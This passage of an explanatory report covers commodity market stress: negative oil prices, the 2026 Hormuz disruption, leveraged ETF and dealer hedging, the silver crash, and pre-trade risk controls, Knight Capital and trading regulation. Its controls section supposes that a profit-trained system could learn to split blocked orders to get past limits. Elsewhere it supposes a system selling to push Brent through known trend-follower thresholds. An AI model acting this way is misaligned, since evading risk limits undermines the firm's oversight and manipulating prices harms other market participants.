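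Interactive Brokers' software could not handle negative oil prices. Its customers held cash-settled oil futures whose final price came from the May contract. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), the system that supplied market data rejected negative prices as errors. Customers couldn't see them or enter limit orders below zero. The program that valued accounts didn't receive the negative prices either, so it overstated their value and did not close positions that lacked enough margin.

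A second flaw let customers take on more risk as the price fell. Interactive Brokers normally required $8,462.50 to open one of these contracts, but its software capped the requirement at the contract's full value. With oil at $2 a barrel, that was $2,000, so the same cash could buy four contracts instead of one. The firm compensated customers for their losses, which it estimated at more than $82.57 million. CME had been warning since 3 April that prices could go negative, and the firm was already testing changes to its software.

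This software followed fixed rules, but a learned trading system would depend on the same kind of data feed. If the feed discards negative prices, the program may keep receiving the last positive one, perhaps a few cents a barrel, and treat oil as extremely cheap. If the program uses logarithmic price changes, as many financial models do, a negative price makes its input undefined.

### The opposite case: Hormuz in 2026

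In 2026 the world was short of accessible oil. The Iran war began in late February, and much of the Persian Gulf's oil could no longer leave through the Strait of Hormuz. In mid-May, CME Group (2026) reported that WTI was back above $100 and that Middle Eastern producers had shut in 10.5 million barrels a day.

Before the war, WTI for December 2026 cost about 10 cents a barrel more than WTI for December 2027, according to CME Group. By May this spread had passed $10. Suppose a learned program had been trained on data in which the spread averaged 10 cents, and it classified 50 cents as unusually wide. It would have sold the 2026 contract and bought the 2027 one, to make 40 cents a barrel if the spread returned to its average. At a spread of $10, it would have lost $9,500 on each pair of contracts. Gains and losses on the two positions largely cancel out if all oil prices rise together, so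 a risk measure based on calm months would have rated the trade as safe.

The whole futures curve shows how the market priced the shortage. The bank MUFG (2026) published the curve for Brent, the main international oil price, on 17 March. Oil cost $104 a barrel for March, $83 for December 2026 and $75 for December 2027. If interest and storage together cost 10% a year, as in the first example, these prices imply a convenience yield of about 40% a year up to December 2026 and 20% for the year after. MUFG took the steep curve to mean that traders expected a sharp but fairly short disruption.

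WTI is delivered in Oklahoma, thousands of miles from the Gulf, but tankers connect the two markets. Asian and European refiners replaced missing Gulf oil with American oil, and US crude exports reached a record 5.6 million barrels a day in May. Without enough ships or export terminals, American oil could have stayed much cheaper. How closely the two prices are linked therefore depends on shipping capacity, which neither price measures.

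The shortage at the front of the curve then briefly disappeared. On 24 June, Brent for September traded 12 cents above Brent for August, the first contango since the war began, according to Reuters' *Brent Enters Contango for First Time Since Iran War Began as Gulf* (2026). An interim deal between Iran and the United States had released stranded tankers, and about 20 million barrels had left the strait within 24 hours. Oil in hand still had extra value. If holding oil costs 10% a year, holding a barrel priced at $80 for a month costs about 67 cents, so a gap of 12 cents still implies a convenience yield of about 8% a year.

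Within three weeks, the curve was shifting again as tensions rose, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Brent oil structure changes to reflect mounting supply risk as Iran tensions* (2026). On 11 August, Oil & Gas 360's *Oil prices settle up as Iran says Strait of Hormuz to stay shut* (2026) reported that prices had risen again. Negotiations and ship movements had changed the regime several times in six months, and a program that uses only past prices would detect each change after other traders had acted on it.

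### Do financial investors move commodity prices?

Storage and transport physically link commodity and derivatives prices. Researchers disagree about the financial link, specifically whether money from investors who never use commodities changes their prices. The dispute grew out of the price boom of 2007 and 2008, by which time large sums had flowed into funds that track commodity futures indexes. *Does the financialization of agricultural commodities impact food security* (2025) recounts how the claim that this buying created a bubble led to political pressure for limits on speculators.

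Tang and Xiong (2012), in *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities*, found that after index investment began to grow in the early 2000s, US futures prices for commodities such as grain and metals moved more and more closely with oil prices. The change was stronger for commodities in two popular indices than for those outside them, as one would expect if investors bought and sold whole baskets of commodities at once.

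An alternative explanation is that the same economic news affected them all. Growing Chinese demand could have raised the prices of oil, copper and soybeans together, and the 2008 recession could have lowered them. The working-paper version of Tang and Xiong's *Index Investment and Financialization of Commodities* found no such joint movement in China's own commodity prices, which counts against an explanation based on Chinese demand alone. However, rules that keep foreign investors out of a market may also shield its prices from world news. The index comparison has a similar weakness because index providers choose large, heavily traded commodities, which may respond more to the world economy anyway.

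In *A Model of Financialization of Commodities*, Basak and Pavlova (2016) show how such an effect could arise in theory. In their model, some investors are fund managers judged against a commodity index. A manager who holds too little of the index falls behind when it rises, so managers buy index commodities partly to protect against this. Their buying raises the prices, volatility and correlations of all commodity futures, and the effect is larger for those in the index. When the model includes storage, higher futures prices make it worthwhile to store more of a commodity, which raises its spot price too. Because the model is theoretical, it can't establish how large the effect was in 2008.

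*New Evidence on the Financialization of Commodity Markets* (Henderson, Pearson and Wang, 2015) examines futures purchases unrelated to news about supply or demand. Banks sell investors notes whose value depends on a commodity price, and hedge them by buying futures. Futures prices rose when banks bought these hedges and fell when they removed them. This is the strongest evidence of cause and effect among these studies, because the investors who bought the notes were not acting on information about the next few days' prices. But it covers price changes around particular trades, not a boom that lasts for years.

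Irwin and Sanders (2012), in *Testing the Masters Hypothesis in Commodity Futures Markets*, tested the claim that index investment caused a bubble in commodity prices. Using the CFTC's quarterly figures on index investment in 19 markets, they found very little evidence that larger positions went with higher returns or volatility. They also found no sign that the positions of two large energy funds led to changes in daily oil and gas prices.

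These results conflict less than they seem to. If a fund's purchase raises the price within an hour and the effect fades within a week, Henderson and colleagues can detect it, but it won't appear in quarterly data. Tests of whether positions predict later prices also miss an effect that happens on the same day. Irwin and Sanders's results are good evidence against a large, lasting bubble, but they don't rule out short-lived effects, which matter more to a program that trades every few minutes.

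Newer research measures how much commodities have in common but doesn't establish why. In *The Anatomy of Commodity Risk*, Aslanidis, Bariviera and colleagues (2026) divided each commodity's risk into three parts: its own conditions, conditions in other commodities of the same sector, and the wider economy. They estimated how strongly weekly returns responded to each and multiplied that response by how unusual conditions were at the time. The sector part made up 42.1% of the total on average and 52.4% for energy, and was especially prominent when commodity markets were under stress.

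Some of that shared risk may come from investors who trade several commodities together. But oil, diesel and petrol also share refineries and shipping routes, so a blocked strait would raise the sector's part even if there were no index funds. A correlation that comes from physical links should last as long as the refineries and pipelines do, while one that comes from investors could fade or reverse when those investors leave. The dispute matters for learned trading systems because a model trained on prices learns the correlation but not its cause.

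### What exchange prices leave out

The first large gap in the data is physical stocks. The US government publishes weekly figures for Cushing, but the April 2020 figure of 76% full did not show how much of the empty space companies had already reserved. Oil at sea is harder to count. Estimates of the amount in floating storage rose from about 49 million barrels at the start of 2020 to 127 million in the third week of April. A model given only exchange prices has to infer stocks from the price differences between delivery months. This works fairly well at first, and the widening difference between May and June oil prices was a warning. But price differences can't show how close the tanks are to their limit, and the May-June difference went from $6.76 to $58.06 in one session.

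Many producers, airlines and investors also hold positions off the exchange through swaps, which are private contracts whose payments depend on a futures price. The Bank of China, for instance, sold savers a product linked to WTI and held futures to cover it. Someone watching the exchange could see trades in futures but not the thousands of savers behind them or when the bank would have to sell. Even the CFTC's staff, who could see individual accounts, left the WTI contract on ICE out of their analysis and did not focus on swaps. A model trained on exchange data may therefore learn how prices respond to ordinary orders but misjudge the effect of a much larger order that a private contract forces a trader to place.

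Prices do not show who holds both physical oil and futures. Suppose a speculator and a firm with a million barrels in its tanks have each sold 1,000 futures contracts, which cover a million barrels. If oil rises by $10 a barrel, both lose $10 million on the futures. The firm's oil gains $10 million in value, which offsets the loss, but the firm still has to find the cash for its margin calls. The two are likely to react differently to the next price move, even though their futures positions are the same.

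Holding both physical contracts and futures can also give a trader a reason to move a price. A refiner that has agreed to buy 2 million barrels at the day's settlement price saves $2 million for every dollar that the settlement falls. If selling futures cheaply lowered the settlement by a dollar, the refiner could lose $500,000 on those sales and still gain $1.5 million overall. A learned model with data on only the futures trades might treat them as a sign of weaker oil demand. A regulator looking for manipulation would also need the physical contract to understand why the refiner made the trades.

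The last gap concerns correlations under stress. Suppose a fund splits its money equally between two commodities, each with a yearly volatility of 30%. At a correlation of 0.1, the fund's volatility is about 22%. At 0.8 it is about 28%, so the fund is over a quarter riskier without having traded. *Does the financialization of agricultural commodities impact food security* cites a 2019 study by Youcef which found that financial links had more effect on commodity markets during extreme price moves. Models have the fewest examples of such periods, and those examples differ from one another. A program that learned from April 2020 to expect the nearest oil contract to fall relative to later ones in a crisis would have bet the wrong way in March 2026.

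## How hedging, rebalancing and margin calls amplify price moves

Traders place many orders in commodity markets because they have little choice. A fund may have promised its investors a fixed amount of leverage, or a speculator may lack the cash for a margin call. These traders mostly buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, which makes the original move larger.

### Leveraged funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is an investment fund whose shares trade on an exchange. A leveraged ETF aims to return a fixed multiple of an asset's daily price change. If silver rises 5% in a day, a silver fund with a leverage of 2 should gain 10%, and an inverse fund with a leverage of −1 should lose 5%.

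Any price move shifts the fund's leverage away from its target, so the fund has to trade to restore it. *Passive funds affect prices* (Todorov, 2021) derives the size of the trade from the fund's leverage, L, its assets at the start of the day, A, and the day's return on silver, R.

1. The fund starts with a silver position worth LA.
2. The price change takes the position to LA(1 + R) and the fund's assets to A(1 + LR).
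3. To have the right leverage for the next day, the fund needs a position of LA(1 + LR).
4. It therefore trades LA(1 + LR) − LA(1 + R) = L(L − 1)RA.

A fund with a leverage of 2 and $1 billion of assets holds $2 billion of silver futures. If silver falls by 30%, the futures are worth $1.4 billion and the fund has $400 million left. To return to a leverage of 2, it has to cut its position to $800 million by selling $600 million of futures.

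An inverse fund of the same size also sells $600 million, because L(L − 1) is 2 for both. It starts by selling $1 billion of futures. After the fall, that position is worth $700 million but the fund's assets have grown to $1.3 billion, so it has to sell more. Funds that bet in opposite directions therefore add to each other's effect. In Todorov's example, $100 in a fund with a leverage of 2 and $100 in an inverse fund have the same net exposure as $100 in an ordinary fund. If the price rises 10%, the first two funds buy another $40 between them, while the ordinary fund buys nothing.

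The funds have to make these trades towards the end of the day. Oakland (2023) warned on the Bank of England's staff blog that this could amplify price moves when markets are most vulnerable. Oakland didn't consider the funds a risk to UK financial stability at the time, but thought they could become one if they grew.

In some markets they are already large. Todorov added up L(L − 1)A for all the funds in a market and expressed the total as a share of the market's size. For oil in April 2020 the share was 53%, so a 10% price fall would have made the funds sell about 5% of the market. The most extreme case was futures on the VIX, an index of how volatile traders expect US shares to be, where the share was 133% in early February 2018. When the funds' benchmark rose by 96% on 5 February, the formula implies that they had to buy more than the entire market.

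Showing that such trades move prices is harder. The formula makes the trades proportional to the price change, so the two would be correlated even if the trades had no effect. For the VIX, Todorov solved this by calculating what the futures should have cost from the prices of options, which the ETFs did not trade. For the nearest contract, the gap between the actual and calculated prices averaged 0.61 volatility points, widened when the funds bought, and exceeded 20 points on 5 February 2018. The calculated price also predicted where the index would end up better than the actual price did, which suggests that the gap was a distortion. For oil, gas and silver, Todorov related the funds' trades to differences between futures and spot prices or between prices for different delivery months. That evidence is weaker because storage and transport also affect those differences.

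### Option dealers

Dealers who sell options have to adjust their hedges as prices move. Suppose a dealer has sold 100 of the oil puts described earlier, with a fixed price of $68, and hedged them by selling 35 futures with oil at $70. If oil falls to $68, the hedge should be about 50 futures, so the dealer sells 15 more, and at $66 another 15. If oil then climbs back through $68 to $70, the dealer buys back 15 futures at each price. The dealer has sold 30 futures at an average of $67 and bought them back at an average of $69, losing $60,000. The $150,000 premium on the puts is meant to cover such costs.

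A dealer who has sold calls on oil hedges by buying futures, and needs more of them as the price rises and fewer as it falls. A dealer who has sold puts must also buy after rises and sell after falls. Traders call this position negative gamma, where gamma is how much an option's hedge changes when the price moves by a dollar.

Dealers' hedging dampens price moves when they own the options. A dealer who has bought the same 100 puts holds 35 futures as a hedge, buys 15 more when oil falls to $68 and sells them when it recovers. Dealers take the other side of their customers' trades, so their gamma is the negative of their customers' gamma, as *Inferring Latent Market Forces* (2025) explains. Their hedging therefore amplifies price moves if customers mostly buy options for protection and dampens them if customers mostly sell options to earn income. This assumes that customers do not hedge their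 own options, which would cancel out the dealers' hedges.

The sign of dealers' gamma can change within weeks. According to City AM's *Markets have entered negative gamma*, dealers in S&P 500 index options moved into negative gamma around the end of March 2026, as tensions in the Strait of Hormuz worsened. Their hedging then helped speed up the fall in US shares.

Each hedging trade also moves the price, which makes a further hedging trade necessary. *Beta-Dependent Gamma Feedback and Endogenous Volatility Amplification in Option Markets* (2025) adds up these rounds:

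total price move = original move / (1 − λG)

Here λ is the price change caused by trading one contract, and G is the number of contracts that dealers must sell for each $1 fall or buy for each $1 rise. If G is 4,000 and trading 1,000 contracts moves the oil price by 10 cents, λG is 0.4 and a $1 fall becomes $1.67. If the order book then thins and the same trade moves the price by 20 cents, λG is 0.8 and a $1 fall becomes $5. If dealers own the options, G is −4,000, and a $1 fall shrinks to 71 cents in the normal market and 56 cents in the thin one.

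A program trained on the normal market could learn that dealers turn a $1 move into a $1.67 move and be badly wrong in the thin market, even though the dealers' positions haven't changed. Once λG reaches 1, the formula gives no sensible answer. *Option pricing with linear market impact and non-linear Black and Scholes equations* (2013) notes that beyond this point, the first round of hedging alone would more than double the original move. Real markets have some protection against this, because an option's gamma shrinks as the market price moves away from the option's fixed price, and other traders may step in.

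### The margin spiral

A price fall brings margin calls, and the clearinghouse may also raise the margin rate because prices have become more volatile. A fund with $100 million of capital illustrates how the two combine. At a margin rate of 11% of a position's value, the fund has bought as much silver as it can, $909 million.

1. Silver falls by 5%. The fund loses $45 million and has $55 million left, with a position worth $864 million.
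2. At a rate of 11%, its remaining capital supports a position of $496 million, so it has to sell $368 million of silver.
3. If the clearinghouse raises the rate to 15%, the capital supports only $364 million, and the fund has to sell $500 million.
4. These sales lower the price and add to volatility, which can cause more losses and another increase in the rate.

A fund that had bought half as much silver would not have to sell any. It would have $77 million left after the fall, and its $432 million position would require $65 million even at a 15% margin. The strength of the spiral therefore depends on how many traders are close to their limits, which exchange prices do not show.

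### The silver crash of January 2026

All of these forces may have been at work when silver crashed on 30 January 2026. Its price had doubled during 2025 and risen by more than 50% in January before it fell by about 30% in one day. These figures come from *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026), published in the *Quarterly Review* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks.

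Reports of the fall in silver differ because they measure different prices. Morningstar's *Why Did Gold and Silver Prices Plunge?* says the spot price was down 35% around midday and 26% at the close, from $115 an ounce to $85. London's benchmark price, which is set in a midday auction, fell 13% that day and another 21% on the next trading day, 2 February. A model trained on the London benchmark would therefore have two large daily falls in its data instead of a single larger one.

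Private investors had driven much of the rally. BIS found that they were the main source of money flowing into silver and gold funds, while institutions held or reduced their positions. Small speculators in futures had also bet on further rises. Leveraged funds' total L(L − 1)A, relative to the market, had doubled during 2025.

The largest known forced sale came from ProShares Ultra Silver, or AGQ, a fund with a leverage of 2. Its assets fell from about $5.2 billion to $1.9 billion that day, according to *How a Leveraged ETF Amplified Silver's Historic Selloff* (sumit, 2026), although investors withdrew only $7 million. Bloomberg calculated that the fund had to sell more than $3 billion of futures, as Ryan reported in *Silver rout worsened by ‘destabilizing’ leveraged ETF spree, BIS says*. The formula gives a similar figure of about $3.3 billion (2 × 1 × 0.314 × $5.2 billion), or roughly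 8,000 contracts of 5,000 ounces each. Both figures are calculations of what the fund needed to sell, not records of its trades. AGQ also uses swaps, so banks on the other side of those contracts may have made some of the sales. The fund has kept the same design, and on 5 June 2026 it fell by about 16% when silver fell by about 8%, as Smith reported in *AGQ Crashed 16% Before Anyone Realized What Was Happening* (2026).

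Accounts differ on when AGQ's selling hit the market. The ETF.com article links it to the midday low, whereas the broker Saxo (2026) describes a wave of selling later in the day. Silver regained some of its losses between midday and the close. The fund's assets fell from $5.2 billion to $1.9 billion, which implies that silver was down almost 32% when the fund valued its position. That is closer to the midday low than to the close, so it fits the ETF.com account better.

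Option dealers probably also contributed. Saxo explains that investors bought calls during the rally, so the dealers who sold them hedged by buying silver futures and kept buying as the price rose. When the price fell, they had to sell those futures. Saxo doesn't say how many they sold.

The role of margin is more disputed. S&P Global's *The rise and fall of the silver price* (2026) blames the crash on margin increases by CME Group, which runs the main US silver market, and above all on an "emergency hike" on 30 January. The exchange's own notices make this unlikely. CME Clearing's *Performance Bond Requirements* (2026) announced a switch from setting margin in dollars to setting it as a percentage of a contract's value after the close on 13 January. CME Clearing then raised the standard rate for silver from 9% to 11% after the close on 28 January. Its 30 January notice raised the rate to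 15%, but only after the close on Monday, 2 February, so traders still needed just 11% on the day of the crash. Some may have sold in anticipation if the notice came out early enough, and the notice could have added to Monday's losses. CME Clearing raised the rate to 18% after the close on 6 February.

The sums involved also count against S&P Global's explanation. As silver fell from $115 to $85, a trader who had bought one contract had to pay $150,000 in cash to cover the loss. At $85, raising the margin rate from 11% to 15% adds $17,000 to the required deposit. The new requirement of $63,750 is almost the same as 11% of the contract's value at $115, because the price had fallen. Margin calls could still have caused many sales that Friday, but mostly because traders had lost money. BIS says more cautiously that small speculators "probably" had to reduce positions quickly as prices fell and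 exchanges raised their requirements.

On the day of the fall, President Trump chose Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve, and the dollar strengthened. Choe (2026), in *Kevin Warsh's Fed nod sends gold plunging and chops 31.4% off silver*, attributes the fall to this choice. BIS agrees that expectations about the dollar and interest rates shifted at about the same time, but finds so large a crash hard to explain by changes in the economy.

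Leveraged funds and option dealers could hardly have started the fall, because neither needs to sell until the price has dropped. But we can't tell from the size of the crash how much they added to it. In the amplification formula, with λG now covering all forced sellers together, a 30% fall could come from news that alone lowers the price by 15% if λG is 0.5, or by 22.5% if λG is 0.25. Distinguishing between these cases would require minute-by-minute records of who sold and why.

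The price afterwards does not settle the question either. If forced sales had pushed silver far below its value, it might have been expected to recover within days, but the London benchmark was only $86.10 on 11 February. The news may have justified most of the fall, or the January price may have been too high, partly because leveraged funds and option dealers had been forced to buy as it rose.

### Trend followers in the oil market

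A fixed trading rule can make a trend-following fund, often called a CTA (commodity trading adviser), sell almost as if it were forced to. For example, a fund might hold 1,000 oil contracts when the price is above its 50-day average and be short 1,000 when it is below. If the average is $90, a fall from $100 to $96 causes no trade, but a fall from $92 to $88 makes the fund sell 2,000 contracts, 1,000 to close its old position and 1,000 to open the new one. Many funds combine several rules, so their positions change in steps rather than all at once.

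Such rules lose money when prices keep changing direction. If the fund buys at $92, sells at $88 and then has to buy again at $92, it loses $4 a barrel each way. In 2025, tariffs and conflicts repeatedly reversed oil prices. Trend followers changed their position in US oil in roughly 80% of weeks and lost money for a third year in a row, the longest losing streak in data going back to 2000. Rigzone's *Iran Risk Hands Oil Algos Early Test* (February 2026) reports these figures from Kpler, a commercial data firm.

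Trend followers' losses did not make them less important. Kpler estimated that they accounted for roughly 15% to 25% of daily volume in the nearest WTI contract during large price moves in 2025, and expected up to 35% in 2026. Their share is smaller on ordinary days. Early in 2026, the funds switched from betting on a fall in oil prices to betting on a rise. WTI gained nearly 7% in a week, then dropped sharply the following Monday as tensions between the United States and Iran seemed to ease.

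A much larger reversal came during the Iran war, on 17 April, when Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz "completely open" for the duration of a ten-day truce between Israel and Lebanon. Brent crude fell by more than $10 a barrel. Kpler's *Strong CTA selling amplifies energy sell-off on Hormuz announcement* (2026) estimated that trend followers sold about 53,500 Brent contracts (53.5 million barrels) within an hour, cutting their net position from 82% long to 27% long, and that they would sell about 17,800 more if the price fell to $82.96.

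The same news led to far fewer sales in WTI. Kpler estimated that trend followers sold only about 4,000 contracts there, going from 81% to 72% long, because WTI had been more volatile and their rules allowed for larger price moves before selling. For example, a rule might be to sell after a fall of twice the usual daily move. If the usual move is $2, a $4 fall triggers a sale, but if it has grown to $4, it takes an $8 fall. Higher volatility can therefore delay trend followers' sales even as it leads clearinghouses to demand more margin.

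WTI still fell by about $8, and European gasoil, a diesel-like fuel, fell even more sharply than crude although trend followers sold only about 4,500 contracts. The news therefore probably caused most of the fall. Comparing Brent with WTI gives, at best, a rough estimate that trend followers added about $2. That estimate may be too high because Brent depends more directly on oil from the Gulf, or too low because arbitrageurs may have sold WTI when Brent became cheaper.

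Kpler also sells this kind of data. Its figures are estimates of what trend followers hold and trade, rather than account records. They would be less accurate if a fund used different thresholds or a manager overrode the rules during a war. The fall from 82% to 27% is best read as what typical trend-following rules would have done.

Sometimes funds instead sell before prices fall. In November 2026, hedge funds cut their bullish positions in crude oil by the most since June before a sharp drop in prices, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash bullish oil bets ahead of post-election price collapse*. The cuts would have left fewer positions to unwind once prices fell, although the figure covers hedge funds in general, not just trend followers.

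### Would learned traders dampen these moves?

The automated traders in these episodes were mostly rule-based. Learned trading systems could change the outcome by predicting these trades, but the effect would depend on how they used the prediction. A trader who knows that a large sale is coming can profit by buying when the forced seller sells, which supports the price, or by selling first and buying back later at a lower price.

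The table shows a simple example of a silver fund with a leverage of 2 and $5 billion of assets. News lowers the silver price from $100 to $90 before the fund trades, and every $1 billion of sales lowers it by another $2.

| What learned traders do | Fall over the day | Fund's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | $1.25 billion |
| Buy half of what the fund sells | 11.1% | $1.11 billion |
| Sell $500 million first and buy it back the next day | 13.8% | $1.38 billion |

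Selling before the fund does makes the price fall further, so the fund has to sell more. Traders who do this sell at about $89.50 and buy back at about $86.75, for a gain of around $15 million. Those who buy from the fund pay about $89.40 and make only about $3 million if silver returns to $90, but lose nearly $60 million if it falls by another 10%.

The day's fall also depends on when the traders who sold first buy back. If they bought from the fund at the close, the fall would be 12.5%, the same as if they had not traded. The earlier drop in price could still trigger margin calls or sales by trend followers, which this example leaves out.

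Rewarding a learned system only for profit would not favour the stabilising strategy. Adding a penalty for holding positions, like the one used to train the market makers described earlier, could even discourage that strategy, because the buyer has to keep the silver until the price recovers.

The case for dampening is stronger on ordinary days. Todorov found that a simple strategy that traded against the distortion in VIX futures had a Sharpe ratio of 1.78, so correcting it paid well on average. The distortion persisted even though anyone who knows a leveraged fund's assets can calculate its next trade from the formula. Todorov's explanation is that trading against the funds, like selling puts, loses money when prices make unusually large moves. A system trained mostly on calm markets might therefore make such trades confidently on ordinary days, then reach its loss limit and stop buying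 during a crash.

Better prediction could matter more where forced trades are harder to see. Dealers don't publish their option positions, so other traders have to estimate them, and *Inferring Latent Market Forces* tests whether language models can detect the hedging patterns those positions produce. Trend followers' thresholds are also private, but Kpler estimates them. A program that expects 17,800 contracts of selling at $82.96 could place bids just below that price. It could also sell at $83.10 to push Brent through the threshold, much as learned speculators exploited trend followers in the simulations described earlier.

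Learned systems might also replace the trend followers. One trained only on oil prices from 2023 to 2025 might learn that large moves usually reverse, and bet against the rise that began with the Iran war. Shipping data could help. Kpler reported on 17 April that traffic through the strait remained far below normal, so a system that tracked tankers might have kept more of its position than a rule based on prices. But if many firms trained their systems on the same tanker data, those systems could all sell when the first ships came through.

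## Limits and stop controls inside trading firms and brokers

A trading firm cannot count on a learned system to limit its own trading in a falling market, so the firm checks each order before sending it to the exchange. Most of these checks are fixed rules, such as a ban on any order for more than 100 contracts. They work the same way whether the order comes from a neural network, a rule-based algorithm or a human trader.

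### From the model to the exchange

Suppose a learned system generates an order to sell 60 WTI contracts for at least $69.90 a barrel, just after a trade at $70. The firm is already short 430 contracts and has orders to sell another 20 waiting in the order book. The table shows the usual checks on the new order, with invented limits.

| Check | Example limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | No sale more than 1% below the last price | 0.14% below, passes |
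| Order size | 100 contracts or $10 million | 60 contracts worth $4.2 million, passes |
| Messages to the exchange | 50 a second | Third this second, passes |
| Daily loss | $400,000 | $150,000 so far, passes |
| Position | 500 contracts in either direction | Could reach 510, blocked |

The order fails only because the position check includes the 20 waiting contracts. Without them, the total would be 490 and the order would pass, but the firm could exceed its limit once all its orders were filled.

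The price collar catches errors such as a misplaced decimal point. The message limit, which counts new orders, changes and cancellations, catches a program stuck in a loop. It needs an exception that allows cancellations in an emergency, because otherwise the firm could not withdraw its orders from the market. The loss limit can stop new trades once the account is down $400,000, but the loss may still grow if the price keeps moving.

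Splitting an order can get it past the size check. If the system sends the 60 contracts as six orders of 10 and a fault keeps repeating them, each order still passes. In guidance to firms and national regulators, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the running total (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

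An order that passes the firm's limits goes to the exchange, either directly or through a broker that applies its own limits. If something still goes wrong, the firm can use its kill switch to cancel every order that has not yet traded. Under the European Commission's regulation, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest in place.

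### Why the checks must not depend on the model

The practitioners who spoke to FMSB described their price, size and position limits as gateway controls that sit outside the AI layer. A model that checked its own orders would repeat its mistakes. The deep hedging network described earlier, for instance, underestimated its losses for the same reason it chose a poor hedge. A language model would also need seconds to approve an order that a fixed rule can check in microseconds. And a firm can test a limit of 500 contracts against every possible position, but it can't test a neural network in every possible market.

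The model must not be able to change the limits. A system trained for profit could learn to split a blocked order into smaller orders that pass the checks. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader but let the trader go ahead, from hard blocks, which a trader can neither override nor avoid by splitting the order. Changing a hard block should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff.

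Fixed limits are easy to test because they don't depend on why the system is trading. For the same reason, they don't distinguish a sale prompted by a false headline from any other sale. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, hard limits alone did not prevent every crash. Limits can also become too loose when liquidity falls. Selling 60 contracts is routine in a deep order book but not when the best bid is for four contracts, the average on 20 April 2020. EU law requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity change. However, lowering a position limit below the firm's current position is risky if the system immediately sells the excess.

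### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. It had position limits, but nothing connected some of them to the software that sent orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a rule-based program then lost the firm more than $460 million:

1. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code in Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones. The technician updated seven of its eight servers and missed the last.
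2. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched this function on.
3. On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function. It should have stopped once each order was filled, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades in 2005 and never retested the function.
4. Over 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

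Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Its 9.5% price collar did not cover these 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At that morning's average pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the router within about a second.

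Knight relied on its staff to notice problems instead. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as warnings.

The technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically at a loss limit, so the firm knew how to build such a stop.

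The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, which Knight agreed to pay without admitting or denying the findings.

Retraining a learned system creates a similar problem, because each new version may behave differently even if nobody has edited the code. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

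### The rules now in force

Knight had violated Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to US securities exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

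The rule therefore requires checks that block orders before they reach the market if they appear to be mistakes or would exceed set credit or capital limits. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's promise to have its own. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

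The EU regulation, RTS 6, is more specific and covers commodity derivatives as well as shares. It requires every check in the table above in some form, along with a kill switch. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat before the system shuts down, and a designated employee must then restart it. Staff must receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. Once a year, firms must test whether their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades of the previous six months. This test would reveal an overloaded server, but not whether a model mishandles a negative oil price.

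RTS 6 does not mention AI. ESMA partly fills this gap in non-binding guidance, where it asks firms to consider, when they set their limits, whether a trading signal comes from a model whose output can vary for the same input. In a 2024 review, ESMA and national regulators found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust.

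US commodity futures have a different regulator, the CFTC, which takes a looser approach. Its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) apply to exchanges, not directly to brokers or traders. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders before execution, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC lets each exchange choose its own limits. The exchange operator ICE supported this because what counts as a disruption differs from market to market.

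Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the principles were too vague to enforce and gave too much discretion to exchanges, whose interests may conflict with safety. The CFTC replied that it would inspect exchanges and had already enforced similar principles against a clearinghouse. That case shows that the CFTC can punish a failure, but a firm would find it harder than under the EU's list to know in advance whether its controls were adequate.

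### A retail investor's agent

These rules place duties on the firms that handle the orders, not on a retail investor who connects a language-model agent to a brokerage account or on the company that made the model. In the United States, the duties depend on what the agent buys. Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to check an order for shares in a silver fund. That rule does not apply to silver futures, but the CFTC's principles require the exchange to check those orders.

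In the EU, the broker would probably be responsible. ESMA does not discuss retail agents, but it says that when only one of the parties behind an algorithm's order is an investment firm, that firm must comply with RTS 6. An approval step like Robinhood's would not change this, because a program would still have chosen the order's price, size or timing. If the agent only suggests a trade and the customer decides the details and enters the order, the trade does not count as algorithmic trading.

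These rules are meant to protect brokers and markets, not to save customers from bad decisions. If an agent puts all of a customer's $1,700 into one failing company, the order is still acceptable under the rules. Some mistakes don't involve an exchange order. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. A price collar would not have prevented this, and Finder says users are responsible for such errors.

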